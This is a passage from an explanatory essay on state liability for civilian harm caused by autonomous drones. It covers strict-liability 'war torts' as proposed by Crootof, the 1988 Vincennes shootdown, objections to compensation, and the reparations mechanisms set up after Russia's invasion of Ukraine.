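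Luck matters much less at this level. Hall and Reed flew one sortie each, but a state that approves 100,000 such sorties should expect about 10 bus strikes. Its chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000, so it can't plausibly call the harm bad luck.

State responsibility doesn't generally require criminal intent, but it requires a breach of some rule, and some rules depend on what the attackers knew. If Reed's state left in a danger it could easily have removed, it may have failed to take feasible precautions, and would then owe reparation. If the drone made a reasonable mistake on a stretch the state had good reason to include, there may have been no breach. Crootof (2022) points out in *The Case for War Torts* that nobody is liable for lawful but harmful acts, however many civilians they hurt. In *Remarks by Brian L. Cox*, Cox (2023) cites an example from another lawyer, Emanuela-Chiara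 Gillard, in which a civilian whose house was an unlawful target would receive compensation, while a neighbor who lost a home to lawful collateral damage would get nothing, though both need it equally.

Even after a breach of the law of war, the victims may never receive compensation. Reisman explains in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* that this law treats an injury to a person as an injury to that person's state. Only the state can claim compensation, and it doesn't have to pass it on to the victims. States also regularly sign away such claims in peace treaties.

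In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system, running in a semi-autonomous mode, had labeled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorized the shot despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but never admitted fault. Crootof suggests that states may object less to paying than to accepting moral blame.

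### War torts

A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. In 2016 Crootof proposed recognizing "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which a state would have to pay. For autonomous weapons the liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone had been careless. Crootof argued that carelessness would be nearly impossible to prove for such complex machines, and that strict liability is the usual rule for useful but inherently dangerous activities.

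Strict liability also gives states a reason to use a dangerous weapon less often. If a state has to pay $500,000 for each of the 12 passengers, a bus strike costs it $6 million. The expected cost is $600 per sortie, or $60 million over 100,000 sorties. Deleting the bus station would save nearly all of this. If the state were liable only for carelessness, it would pay nothing for strikes that happened despite reasonable care, and would have no financial reason to fly fewer sorties.

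Deliberate randomness weakens one of Crootof's arguments, because investigators can often establish whether someone was careless if the state has kept the approval file and a log of the random draw. But those records belong to the state, and a bus passenger's family is unlikely to get them. Strict liability would let the family claim compensation without them.

The 2016 proposal still required a serious violation, so it might not have covered a reasonable mistake after a fair draw. It could also have encouraged an army to switch to artillery, which might kill more civilians but wouldn't carry the same strict liability. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) closed both gaps by extending the proposal to any act that harms civilians, lawful or unlawful and with any weapon.

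Human Rights Watch (2015) gives reasons to want punishment as well as compensation. Punishing a guilty person deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing someone condemned, and helps to avoid collective blame. A rich state might also treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians. Crootof answers that the same act can be both a crime and a tort, so the state can pay while prosecutors pursue anyone who acted recklessly or on purpose. If nobody did, there is no guilty person to condemn, and victims get either compensation or nothing.

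Another objection is that taxpayers who had no say in the attack would pay for it. *Whose War Is It Anyway* warns that excessive reparations for a war of aggression can become a form of collective punishment. That is a fair concern about reparations for a whole war, but much less so about $6 million for a bus. If the taxpayers don't pay, the whole loss falls on the passengers' families, who had even less say in the attack.

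The hardest problem is getting states to agree to liability. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage across borders, but few have come into force. When Crootof wrote in 2016, only 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. But Crootof pointed out that many states already make voluntary payments. The United States, for example, paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Crootof also expected that, without state liability, a terrible accident for which no one was guilty would lead courts to stretch criminal law to cover someone.

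Russia's invasion of Ukraine has brought part of the idea closer. In November 2022 the UN General Assembly called for an international mechanism for reparation and a register of damage. The Council of Europe set up the register in 2023, and in December 2025 more than 30 states signed a convention to create a claims commission. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, argues that such one-off bodies help only specific, politically popular groups, and that a permanent system would do better. The commission for Ukraine deals with Russia's unlawful acts, so if a Ukrainian drone made a fair draw from an approved list and hit a bus by a reasonable mistake, the passengers' families would have no claim.
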